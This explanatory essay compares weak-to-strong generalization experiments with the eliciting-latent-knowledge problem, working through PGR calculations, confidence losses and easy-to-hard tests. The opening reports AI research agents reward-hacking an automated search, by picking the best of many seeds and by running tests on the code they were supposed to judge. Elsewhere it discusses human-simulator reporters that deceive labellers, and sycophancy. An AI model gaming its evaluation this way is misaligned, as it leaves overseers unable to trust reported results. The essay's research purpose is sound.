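In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds (the starting values for the random parts of training), kept the student that scored best, as in the 20-method example, and used it to train the next generation. On the coding data, agents wrote and ran tests on the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the right answers without needing the weak supervisor or the strong model.

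None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues say that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods and so can't also use for an unbiased final score. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

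Whether the legitimate gains are real depends on how the methods did on new tasks, and the summary gives the figures:

| Method | Chat preferences (used for the search) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method in the transfer test | not given | 0.75 | worse than no gain |

The best method's PGR of 0.47 on code was about double what the best human-tuned method achieved there. A method that only exploited the chat data would be unlikely to do that, so the search found something useful. But PGR fell by half from one dataset to the next, so 0.97 is a poor prediction of PGR on a new task. The researchers also let themselves adjust settings on the new datasets, though not change the methods, so these figures may be slightly too high.

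The evidence from production is weaker still. The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not give a significant improvement. Anthropic describes it as the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

Harder test items don't reliably expose shortcuts either. The mathematics and code data each included a second test set of harder or different problems, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones.

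That advice assumes that the new datasets come with correct answers. Where they don't, the search has to judge training methods by human approval instead. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization pressure concentrates agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A search based on human approval would favour training methods whose reporters sound right to people.

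### Judging a method without an answer key

Researchers need correct answers to score the experiment, because without them nobody could say whether the student beat its supervisor. That doesn't justify using the same answers to choose the student, since a team can settle on its method and settings before looking at the answers.

Researchers can also use correct answers to test ways of judging that don't need them. For example, they needed the correct answers to learn that stopping by weak labels captured about a third of the possible gain on language tasks. If a rule picks good students on many tasks where people can check the answers, that is some reason to use it where they can't.

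Burns and colleagues suggest three properties that a well-elicited student should have and that an experimenter may be able to measure without correct answers. The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The desired behaviour should come naturally to the model, so that training doesn't have to change the model much. The student's answers should be consistent with each other. The first property is hard to use alone, because without correct answers an experimenter can count disagreements but can't tell which are improvements.

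Rewarding students for consistency has had mixed results. Burns and colleagues rewarded students for giving the same answer to a reworded question and saw no improvement on the language datasets they tried. One of the methods found by Anthropic's agents had more success with a different version, which showed the student two chatbot responses in both orders and rewarded it for being confident and for preferring the same response each time. This reward used no labels, and the complete method, which had several other parts, reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. But the agents knew the method was good only because they received its PGR from the server.

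For ELK, consistency has a more basic limitation. A person who believes that the diamond is safe will also believe that nobody has stolen it and that the pedestal isn't empty. A human simulator can reproduce all of these beliefs, which are consistent with each other. Consistent answers therefore don't show that the reporter is honest, although inconsistent ones are a sign that something is wrong.

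In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at a FAR.AI event, Leike (2024) discusses yes-or-no tasks that have no available labels. He describes two established ways of measuring progress. One is to look at outcomes, for example by running code to see whether it works. The other, called sandwiching, is to pay people with more expertise than those in the experiment for better labels. He argues that neither will work indefinitely, because at some point there are no better experts to hire, and nobody wants to carry out an agent's plan to find out whether it harms someone.

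In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge directly, and still have some ground truth. He calls having all three at once "the whole problem".

Leike's preferred substitute is to damage an answer on purpose. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the damaged version is very probably worse, and a good judge should prefer the original. It is hard, though, to make the damage resemble natural flaws. His team at OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained a model to criticize code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers, and the trained critic missed far fewer of them than the ChatGPT baseline. Leike estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using about 30 times more pretraining compute. The team then asked people to judge code without planted flaws, and used hidden tests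 to determine which solutions worked. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was within the noise. Such evaluations are noisy, so the critic may still have been useful, but the result shows that a clear success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

People can plant only the flaws they can think of, and the ELK proposal to have a human operator stage thefts has the same limitation. Leike therefore also proposes adversarial evaluations, in which developers train a model to introduce flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible. In a related experiment, his team trained a "sneaky" model to solve grade-school math problems incorrectly in ways that a smaller model would accept as right. The team needed the correct answers to reward the sneaky model for being wrong.

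On a task without correct answers, developers could instead tell a model to damage an answer and assume that it did. The resulting label would be correct only if the model followed the instruction and the change made the answer worse. If the flaw is too subtle for people to see, developers would have to trust the model on both points.

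## Test items like the training items, and test items nobody can judge

Weak-to-strong experiments can have an answer key because their test items are ordinary benchmark questions. These come from the same source as the training items, so the test is in-distribution. For the chess task, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. The supervisor is about as likely to be wrong on a test puzzle as on one it labelled for training, and for the same reasons. If it regularly gets some type of position wrong, the student has probably seen that type in training, labelled with a wrong move.

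In ELK, by contrast, people train the reporter on scenarios with a weak AI but want to use it when a stronger AI may fool them. An in-distribution test, on fresh scenarios with the weak AI, would be easy to score but couldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because both would answer every question correctly.

### What the labels favour

The two setups also differ in how well the truth fits the training labels. Take 1,000 training items and two possible models. One always gives the true answer, the other always gives the supervisor's answer, and each puts 95% probability on its answer. In the weak-to-strong case, suppose the supervisor has mislabelled 200 of the items. The table gives each model's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label (lower is better).

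| Model | Weak labels, 20% wrong | ELK baseline, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Gives the supervisor's answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The truthful model could reduce its loss on the weak labels by lowering its confidence. But even at the best level, 80% on every answer, its loss is 0.50, about ten times the copier's. Training on weak labels therefore strongly favours copying, whereas in the ELK baseline the two models have equal loss. A student that copies perfectly has a PGR of zero.

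Students still outperform their supervisors because they don't copy them perfectly. How quickly a student learns its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues found that students learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions than when the errors came from a real small model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

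In the ELK baseline, both reporters fit the training data equally well, and neither longer training nor more easy scenarios would change that. Which one the learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first. This tendency could favor either reporter. Translating might be simple if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, while simulating a person might be simple if the predictor already models people well.

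The experiment is harder than ELK in that its labels penalize true answers, but easier in that those labels cover every type of item in the test, including types that the supervisor finds difficult but usually gets right. So neither a student that beats its supervisor nor one that copies it shows whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator.

Real human labels would probably have both problems, since some would be wrong and none would cover the worst cases. A developer could try to get closer to the ELK baseline by discarding doubtful labels. Burns and colleagues tried this by training only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class where the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

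This filtering works only if more confident labels are more likely to be correct. That was typically true of the small models' labels, but a person who watches a video of a perfect fake diamond is confident and wrong, so the filter would keep that label. The ELK baseline avoids the problem by limiting what the AI in the vault can do, so it doesn't rely on labellers to recognize when they've been fooled.

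### A PGR of 0.8 with every deceptive item wrong

An in-distribution test can include deceptive items and still give a high score to a student that fails on all of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the supervisor gets 200 of them wrong. Its errors on 160 of these have no pattern that a student could easily learn. The other 40 are deceptive, meaning something in them reliably leads the supervisor to the wrong answer. The student corrects the first 160 errors and copies the other 40. A large model trained on correct labels gets everything right.

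| Items | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 96% | 100% | (96 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.8 |
| The 40 deceptive items | 0% | 0% | 100% | (0 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0 |

The student behaves as we would expect from the experiment with noisy labels, in which students removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. In this example, PGR is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student corrects. Deceptive items make up a fifth of those errors, so failing on all of them can lower the student's PGR by at most 0.2.

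That share may change in use, since the vault's search procedure may favour plans that fool people. Suppose the search raises the number of deceptive items from 40 to 400 in 1,000, with 160 scattered errors as before. The supervisor's accuracy is now 44% and the student's is 60%, so PGR is 16/56, or about 0.29. The student is unchanged, and its PGR would have been 1 if the dataset had contained no deceptive items.

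An experimenter with an answer key could report PGR separately for items on which the supervisor was confidently wrong. This would be more informative than the overall figure, although the key itself would be wrong on some of those items. It would still not reproduce ELK's split, because the student would have trained on deceptive items with wrong labels, whereas in ELK it would have no labels for them.

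### Correct labels, but only for easy items

Burns and colleagues also ran experiments closer to the ELK baseline, on a problem they call easy-to-hard generalization. They trained the student on correct labels for easy items only, with no labels from a weak supervisor, and then tested it on harder items.

Chess puzzles suit this well because each has an Elo rating, which measures its difficulty by how human players fare against it. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and defined hard puzzles as those rated 2000 or more. Averaged over all test puzzles, the trained models did well and beat the same models without puzzle training. Training on easy puzzles often helped on puzzles rated up to about 1500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the trained models did no better than the untrained ones, and sometimes slightly worse.

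The average again hid a failure on the items of most interest. But this is weak evidence about ELK, because a puzzle can be hard without being misleading. The models may have failed because they couldn't find the best move, whereas ELK concerns cases where the model has the answer and doesn't report it. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how hard the task was for the models. They cover the whole solution, while the models had to give only the first move, and a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

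The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues made two kinds of rating. One used models of increasing size, each trained on correct answers. An item's difficulty was the smallest size at which that model and every larger one answered it correctly. For example, if the smallest of four models answers correctly, the next fails and the two largest succeed, the item's difficulty is the size of the third model. Even when every label was correct and the number of training items was held constant, including harder items in training generally raised accuracy. Large models trained only on easy items still often did well.

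For the other kind of rating, GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and judged which was easier. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did well on the rest, and accuracy rose more steeply with student size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that the ratings may be noisy. If so, some training items rated easy were hard, which would make the generalization look better than it was. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

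"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes easy-to-hard generalization as a covariate shift, in which the items change between training and test but the labels always follow the correct rule. The paper's main experiment is closer to concept shift, in which the training labels follow a different rule from the test labels. According to the paper, it is unclear which setup is more relevant to aligning future models. For ELK's baseline strategy, covariate shift is clearly more relevant, though mistakes in the human labels would add a concept shift.

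### Third-grade questions and college exams

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results on easy-to-hard generalization. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70b, a large open model at the time, and four datasets: grade-school science questions, high school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining facts, and grade-school word problems. They measured difficulty in several ways, including by school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. These measures correlated only weakly with each other, so they tested each one separately.

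For each measure, they adapted the model with either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. In the simplest version they just put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Their score resembles PGR but has a different starting point:

Supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples)

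Hase and colleagues' score measures gains from the strong model's accuracy with no examples, while PGR measures them from the weak supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% on the hard questions, and the strong model gets 70% with no examples, 78% after easy ones and 80% after hard ones. Hase and colleagues' score is then 8/10, or 80%, and PGR is 18/20, or 90%. A model that learned nothing from training would score 0 on their measure but have a PGR of 50%, because it was already better than the supervisor. The choice of baseline matters in practice, because in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no training on puzzles.

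With solved examples in the prompt, the recovered share was between 70% and 100% on all the human measures of difficulty. On the science questions and the high school and college questions, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Fine-tuning gave similar results except on the word problems, where models trained on easy data did noticeably worse on hard items. Results differed little across model sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

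The score fell as the jump in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%, which is still a lot for such simple material. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty. They suggest the examples may prompt it to answer according to an internal representation of truth. The examples did more than show the model the answer format, since trivially simple ones in the same format didn't work as well.

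They also found that if people mislabel 10% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, training on the easy questions gives better accuracy on hard questions. The comparison varied only how often labels were wrong, and errors could do more damage at the same rate if all the labellers were fooled in the same way. Still, the result supports the decision in the ELK baseline to leave situations that people don't understand out of the training data.

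The "hard" test questions in these experiments were difficult for people, but every one had a reliable human answer. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label correctly. Because people can answer the test questions, a human simulator, meaning a model that answers as a well-educated person would, also does well on the college exams. The scores therefore don't distinguish it from a model that reports what it believes to be true. The team also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

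### Test items that separate two rules

A test can distinguish the two reporters only if they answer some of its items differently. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023), Clymer, Baker and colleagues built a large set of tests, some of which include such items. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

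Most of the pairs are "extreme" distribution shifts, where the test data differs greatly from the training data but isn't designed to cause a particular mistake. LLaMA models often did well on these. The 30-billion-parameter version, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, was right 84% of the time on US history questions. Some extreme shifts went from easy to hard tasks, with difficulty defined by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. Training on easy visual puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests gave about 75% accuracy on much harder ones. But two of the six easy-to-hard pairs, one with general instructions and one with code, ended up in a benchmark of 15 shifts that the team chose partly because ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on them.

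The remaining pairs test for specific failures. A typical pair trains the model on ordinary instructions and exam questions, where the response that follows the instruction is also the one a helpful, knowledgeable person would write. In the test items, the two differ. In some items, the wrong response repeats a common human misconception or agrees with a mistaken user. In others, the instruction mentions a $100 reward for disobeying it. The models that had done well on the extreme shifts often chose the wrong response on these items. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned features that correlated with following instructions in training, and had not learned to judge whether a response follows them.

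They seem instead to have learned something resembling the preferences of the underlying language model. Without any training as a judge, a language model can choose between two responses by picking the one to which it assigns a higher probability. The trained model matched this crude rule on 70% of the test examples, but matched the correct answer on only 66%. Larger models generalized better across the extreme shifts but, on average, not across the probing ones.

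The comparison of training methods is a direct warning about in-distribution tests. Clymer and colleagues compared several methods on the 15 benchmark shifts:

| Method | Accuracy in-distribution | Improvement after a shift (about 48% possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (LoRA) | 94% | 4% |
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |

Mass Mean Shift classifies responses by a direction in the model's internal activations. The last column compares each method with the crude rule of picking the more probable text, as a share of what the model could achieve. Choosing between these two methods by in-distribution accuracy would mean picking the one that does worse on the shifts. But even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

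The test items in these experiments are "hard" in both senses. The easy-to-hard pairs contain difficult items, while many of the probing items are easy to answer correctly but contain something misleading. The probing pairs most resemble the tie in ELK, because several rules fit the correct training labels and only the test shows which one the model learned. The wrong responses in the misconception items also resemble the human simulator's errors, because many people would believe them.

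The resemblance is limited because no supervisor was deceived in the experiment and people know the right answer to every item. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgements, so a method that passes every test might still produce a human simulator. The failures are more informative than successes would have been, because they show that correct labels on ordinary items can leave a model with the wrong rule. However, the models are from 2023, and newer ones may fail on different items.

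### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the supervisor trains on correct labels from one source, then labels items from another. The student trains on those labels and is tested on items from the same new source, so its test items still resemble its training items. The motivating example is a radiologist who is used to one type of machine and misreads scans from another.

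The clearest comparison uses a small image model, AlexNet, which learned to classify clean photographs and then supervised a much stronger model, DINO. Burns and colleagues had tested this pair on ordinary photographs and found a PGR of about 42%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports accuracies for a similar test that give a PGR of about 61%. When the photographs to be labelled were distorted, DINO did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types of distortion.

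Three other image datasets had more natural changes, with photographs from new camera locations, new hospitals or new time periods. Plain training gave an average PGR of 1.8%, and the confidence term, which had done well on language tasks, gave 2.8%. PGR fell less on text. For a pair of Qwen models, it was 30% on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, against 53% when the reviewers were familiar. The unfamiliar setting also had more training items, which would tend to raise its PGR, so the change in reviewers may lower PGR by more than this comparison shows.

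The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. It works in two stages:

1. Train the student only on items where all the supervisors agree, giving each supervisor equal weight.
2. Train it on all items, and let it adjust the weight of each supervisor as it learns.

With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three image datasets to 16.1%. On the product reviews, the Qwen student reached a PGR of 86%, although the gap there was only 4.4 points of accuracy. The student usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, even though it was given no correct labels for that data.

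"Hard" here means unfamiliar. The remedy works because supervisors vary a lot in accuracy on unfamiliar items, so choosing among them helps. People who watch the same doctored video would probably all be fooled. Because they all agree, RAVEN would count the scene as an easy item and train the student on the wrong label from the start. The supervisors in the main experiments differ only in their random starting values, and the researchers doubt that this captures the variety of human annotators.

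The results show that PGR measured on familiar material can greatly overestimate PGR when supervisors have to judge something new, but they don't show what happens when the student is tested on items unlike those it trained on, which is the change that matters most in ELK.

### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

Harris and colleagues study feedback that is consistently misleading, and they present their method, evaluation-conditioned training, partly as an approach to ELK. Each training prompt describes the evaluator and its flaws. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model learns how answers depend on the evaluator and extends that pattern to an evaluator with no flaws.

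In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a single-digit addition problem, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, must say whether it is correct. The model earns a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one, where *s* represents how easily the evaluator is fooled by agreement. For accepting a right answer, it earns 1 or *s*, whichever is larger, and for rejecting one it earns nothing. During training, the prompt states the value of *s*, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. In the final test, the prompt describes an evaluator with *s* = 0.

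Without the description, this is nearly the same tie as in ELK. Compare a model that always tells the truth with one that always agrees. They earn the same on right answers, since both accept them. On wrong answers the truthful model earns 1 and the agreeable one earns *s*, which averages 1 if its values are spread evenly over the range. So the basic reward gives no reason to prefer either, and the model's existing tendencies should decide. The results are consistent with that:

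| Training | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The model was sycophantic before training and stayed so unless it had correct descriptions. The last row averages nine runs that differed only in random seed. Six learned to follow the description and three stayed sycophantic, so the mean doesn't describe a typical run. A developer who trained only one model would have had roughly a one in three chance of getting a sycophantic one.

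Correct descriptions help because they break the tie between telling the truth and agreeing. When the prompt states a value of *s* below 1, telling the truth earns more reward. Training therefore includes many cases in which honesty earns more reward, identified by the stated value of *s*, and *s* = 0 continues the same trend.

The other experiment had no such honest cases. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts that were all slanted, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased text, though no training text had that label. It gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, given the same request and no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. An AI model graded the responses, and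 a closely related model had written the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as showing only the direction of the effect.

Here "hard" means misleading. Single-digit addition is easy, and the model almost certainly knew the sums, which makes the experiment a better match for ELK than a set of difficult exam questions. But the developers knew exactly how the feedback was wrong and could describe the error in every prompt. They also had evaluators who were more or less gullible and feedback slanted in both directions, with "unbiased" somewhere in between.

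In the vault example, a developer could describe how carefully each labeller had checked for tampering, then ask the model how an evaluator who misses nothing would answer. This might well help with tampering that only careful people catch, but it would not help with tampering that nobody can catch, because the training data would contain no case where that evaluator and a very careful human disagree.

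A closer test of ELK's baseline would train the student on correct labels for items that don't fool the supervisor, then score it only on items that do. The experimenter would have to know the correct labels for the second group and withhold them from the student. Tests of measurement tampering, in which sensors report a good outcome that didn't happen, have much of this structure. So do experiments that train probes on easy items in models that developers have deliberately taught to answer wrongly in certain contexts.

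## Two-way labels and open-ended answers

The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has two possible answers, as does every question in the 22 language tasks of Burns and colleagues. Many of the original datasets did not have this form, so the team converted each multiple-choice question by pairing it with each candidate answer and asking whether the pair was correct. For example, a question about which gas plants absorb, with four gases to choose from, becomes four items, one labeled "yes" and three labeled "no". The team aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question, so only one of the three wrong pairs would stay. Random guessing then scores 50%, compared with 25% on the original question.

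The conversion loses some information. The model judges each answer alone instead of picking the best of four. One dataset asked whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The team merged the last two, so "no" can mean either that the text contradicts the statement or that the text doesn't settle it. This matters little for ELK, since Christiano and colleagues set unclear cases aside.

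Two-way questions also make mistakes easy to correct. A student that doubts its supervisor's "yes" can only switch to "no", whereas a student that doubts a chess move still has to find a better one. A reporter asked about the diamond chooses between two answers, as the student does in the language tasks. ELK's reporter should be able to answer in ordinary language, but ELK's central questions need only one-word answers, so the answer format separates the two problems less than it seems to. The even split between "yes" and "no" in the language tasks is a bigger difference, because the best-known weak-to-strong method uses it and the vault example has no such split.

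### The confidence term on a batch of six

With the confidence term, the training loss for an item is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

- f is the student's probability for "yes".
- f_w is the weak supervisor's probability for "yes".
- f̂_t is the student's own verdict, which is 1 if f is above the threshold t and 0 otherwise.
- t is the threshold, set anew for each batch so that exactly half the items lie above it.
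- α is the weight on the student's verdict. It rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.
- CE is cross-entropy. For a target g, CE(f, g) = −[g ln f + (1 − g) ln(1 − f)], which is smallest when f equals g.

This is the same as training towards the mixed target described earlier, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t. The real batches had 32 items. Here is a batch of six, with α = 0.75:

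| Item | Student f | Weak label f_w | Verdict f̂_t | Mixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.975 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.850 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.900 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.175 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.050 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.150 |

Three items must count as "yes", so the threshold falls between 0.58 and 0.64, say at 0.6. On item B, the student and the supervisor disagree. The cross-entropy is 1.055 against the weak label and 0.223 against the student's own "yes" answer, so the loss is 0.25 × 1.055 + 0.75 × 0.223 = 0.431. Plain training would pull the student down from 0.80 towards 0.40. With the confidence term, training pulls it up slightly, towards 0.85.

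Both models lean towards "yes" on item D, but three other items have higher probabilities, so the verdict is "no" and the target is 0.175. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the target would have been 0.925. If the batch contains three items of each class, and A, B and C are the positive ones, the threshold corrects an error that both models made. If D is also positive, the target trains the model towards the wrong answer. Even in a balanced dataset, a random batch of 32 has exactly 16 positive items only about 14% of the time, so some items near the threshold will get the wrong verdict.

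If the threshold were fixed at 0.5, a student rewarded for agreeing with itself could bring the second part of the loss close to zero by answering "yes" to everything with near certainty. The moving threshold also prevents this, because half of those confident answers would count as wrong.

The balancing made little difference in most cases, so the threshold can't account for the whole gain from the confidence term. Burns and colleagues also mention negative results with confidence losses when the classes were very uneven or when they left out the balancing. They were discussing simpler variants, so this may not fully apply to the main version.

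The term doesn't always help, even on two-way tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students supervised by GPT-2 and trained with the term had a PGR of 61% on science questions and 27% on common-sense reading questions, but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions, meaning they did worse than their supervisor. Plain training gave a positive PGR on all three tasks.

### When almost every scene is safe

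Suppose 5 scenes in 1,000 contain a theft that people can't detect, and the other 995 are safe. Training in batches of 32 with the original threshold would label 16 scenes per batch as tampered with, although on average only 0.16 scenes per batch contain a theft. A safe scene that a person confidently labelled safe could then get a target of about 0.75 for "tampered".

Estimating the share from the human labels would give zero here, so every verdict would be "safe" and the confidence term would reinforce the human error. A fixed threshold of 0.5 needs no estimate, but it allows the shortcut again, and the shortcut is hard to notice here because "always safe" is right 99.5% of the time.

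The developers can't know the true share of tampered scenes, because nobody can count undetectable thefts. If they did know it, they could set the threshold over a large pool instead of a batch, for instance by counting the 50 most suspicious scenes in 10,000 as tampered with. Staging thefts until half the training scenes contain one would balance the training data, but the split in use would still be very different.

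Burns and colleagues tried a variant that needs no share. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. On item B above, "yes" gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "no" gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the target is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The variant consistently beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main version. It would also do badly in the vault. If a person puts 1% on tampering and the reporter puts 90%, the target is only about 8%, because the more confident party has more influence and the person is more confident than the reporter.

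Uneven classes also change what PGR measures. In the example with five thefts, people who call every scene safe are right 99.5% of the time. A reporter that catches all five thefts but raises five false alarms is also right 99.5% of the time, so with a ceiling of 100% its PGR is 0. On a test with equal numbers of safe and tampered scenes, the same reporter would score about 99.7% and the people 50%, for a PGR of about 0.99. The balanced test better shows that the reporter has found the thefts, but it hides that half of the reporter's alarms in the original example are false, which the owner of the vault would want to know.

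### Chess moves and pairs of responses

In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game and writes the next one instead of answering "yes" or "no". Its answer is correct only if it matches the puzzle's solution. The weak label is the supervisor's single most likely move, without a probability. The threshold therefore can't be applied here, and Burns and colleagues say their balancing is feasible only when there are few classes.

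PGR rose with student size on language tasks, but on chess it fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. Part of the fall comes from how PGR is calculated. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and students of two sizes both reach 30%. If correct labels would take the smaller student to 45% and the larger one to 70%, their PGRs are 10/25 = 0.4 and 10/50 = 0.2. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy looked flat as the student grew, so the larger students fell further short of what they could reach with correct labels.

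More copying by larger students doesn't explain this, because agreement with the supervisor fell as students grew, as it did on language tasks. In chess, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which is impossible when there are only two answers. Accuracy kept rising with student size when training went through two intermediate model sizes, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

The experiment can't show that the open format caused the falling PGR, because chess also differed from the language tasks in using hard labels, five passes through the data instead of two, and no early stopping.

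Reward modelling is a useful check because its labels are two-way. The model scores each of two responses, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that the rater preferred the second. Scores of 0.4 and 1.2, for example, give a probability of about 69%. Randomly ordering the responses also splits the labels about evenly, since swapping the two responses turns a "first" into a "second". Yet PGR was low on this task too, and the confidence term didn't fix that, so two-way labels with an even split are not enough for good results.

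A pairwise label also gives less information than a yes-or-no label, because it ranks two responses without showing whether both are false. This is easy to fix for ELK by making the two responses "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone", but that turns the task back into a yes-or-no question.

### Learning which weak labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, test weak-to-strong training on multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics and chess. Their method chooses which weak labels to use:

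1. The weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers.
2. A small network learns to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer, whether the answer is right.
3. The supervisor answers questions from the target dataset, and the network scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The labelled questions came from a different dataset than the target for multiple choice and mathematics, but from the same one for chess. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

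| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7 → 8 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The students beat their supervisors on all three kinds of task, even with randomly chosen weak labels. But in the first two rows, they were already ahead before any training. On multiple choice, the untrained student has a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure "recovery" starting from the untrained student's score, as Hase and colleagues did. By that measure, students trained on randomly chosen weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain on multiple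 choice, and those trained on trusted labels recovered 101%. In mathematics, the student recovered 91% even though about 31% of the supervisor's trusted answers were wrong.

The same measure overstates recovery for chess. The untrained models scored zero at every size, probably because they didn't answer in the required form, so learning the form alone counts as recovery. The OLMo2 student in the last row has a recovery of 76% but a PGR of only 0.50.

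In the third row, the student scores higher than its "ceiling" model. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the student trained on, and the ceiling model had a less useful set. The supervisor's moves were also sometimes better than the official ones. The chess engine Stockfish preferred many of the trusted moves that the dataset marks as wrong. A task with many acceptable answers needs a more forgiving scorer than an exact match, and the vault has no engine like Stockfish to provide one.

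These results don't show the decline in PGR that Burns and colleagues found in chess. With random weak labels and the same Qwen3 supervisor, PGR works out at 0.94, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.95 for students of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The range of sizes is much narrower than in the original experiment, though, so a decline could still appear with larger gaps between supervisor and student. A chain in which each student supervises the next again helped, raising the largest student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%.

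Format does limit the trust function itself, which worked on new datasets of the same form but got worse when moved to a different one, such as from multiple choice to chess. A developer would therefore want labelled questions in the form that the reporter will face, which is one more reason to ask the reporter yes-or-no questions. A more serious obstacle is that the method reads the supervisor's activations, so it can't be used when the supervisor is a person.

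### When the label is a whole answer

A yes-or-no label only indicates which answer is right, so the student can work out why in its own way. A written answer also contains the supervisor's reasoning, wording and mistakes, and a student trained to reproduce it learns all three. The claim that students exceed their supervisors is therefore least secure for written answers.

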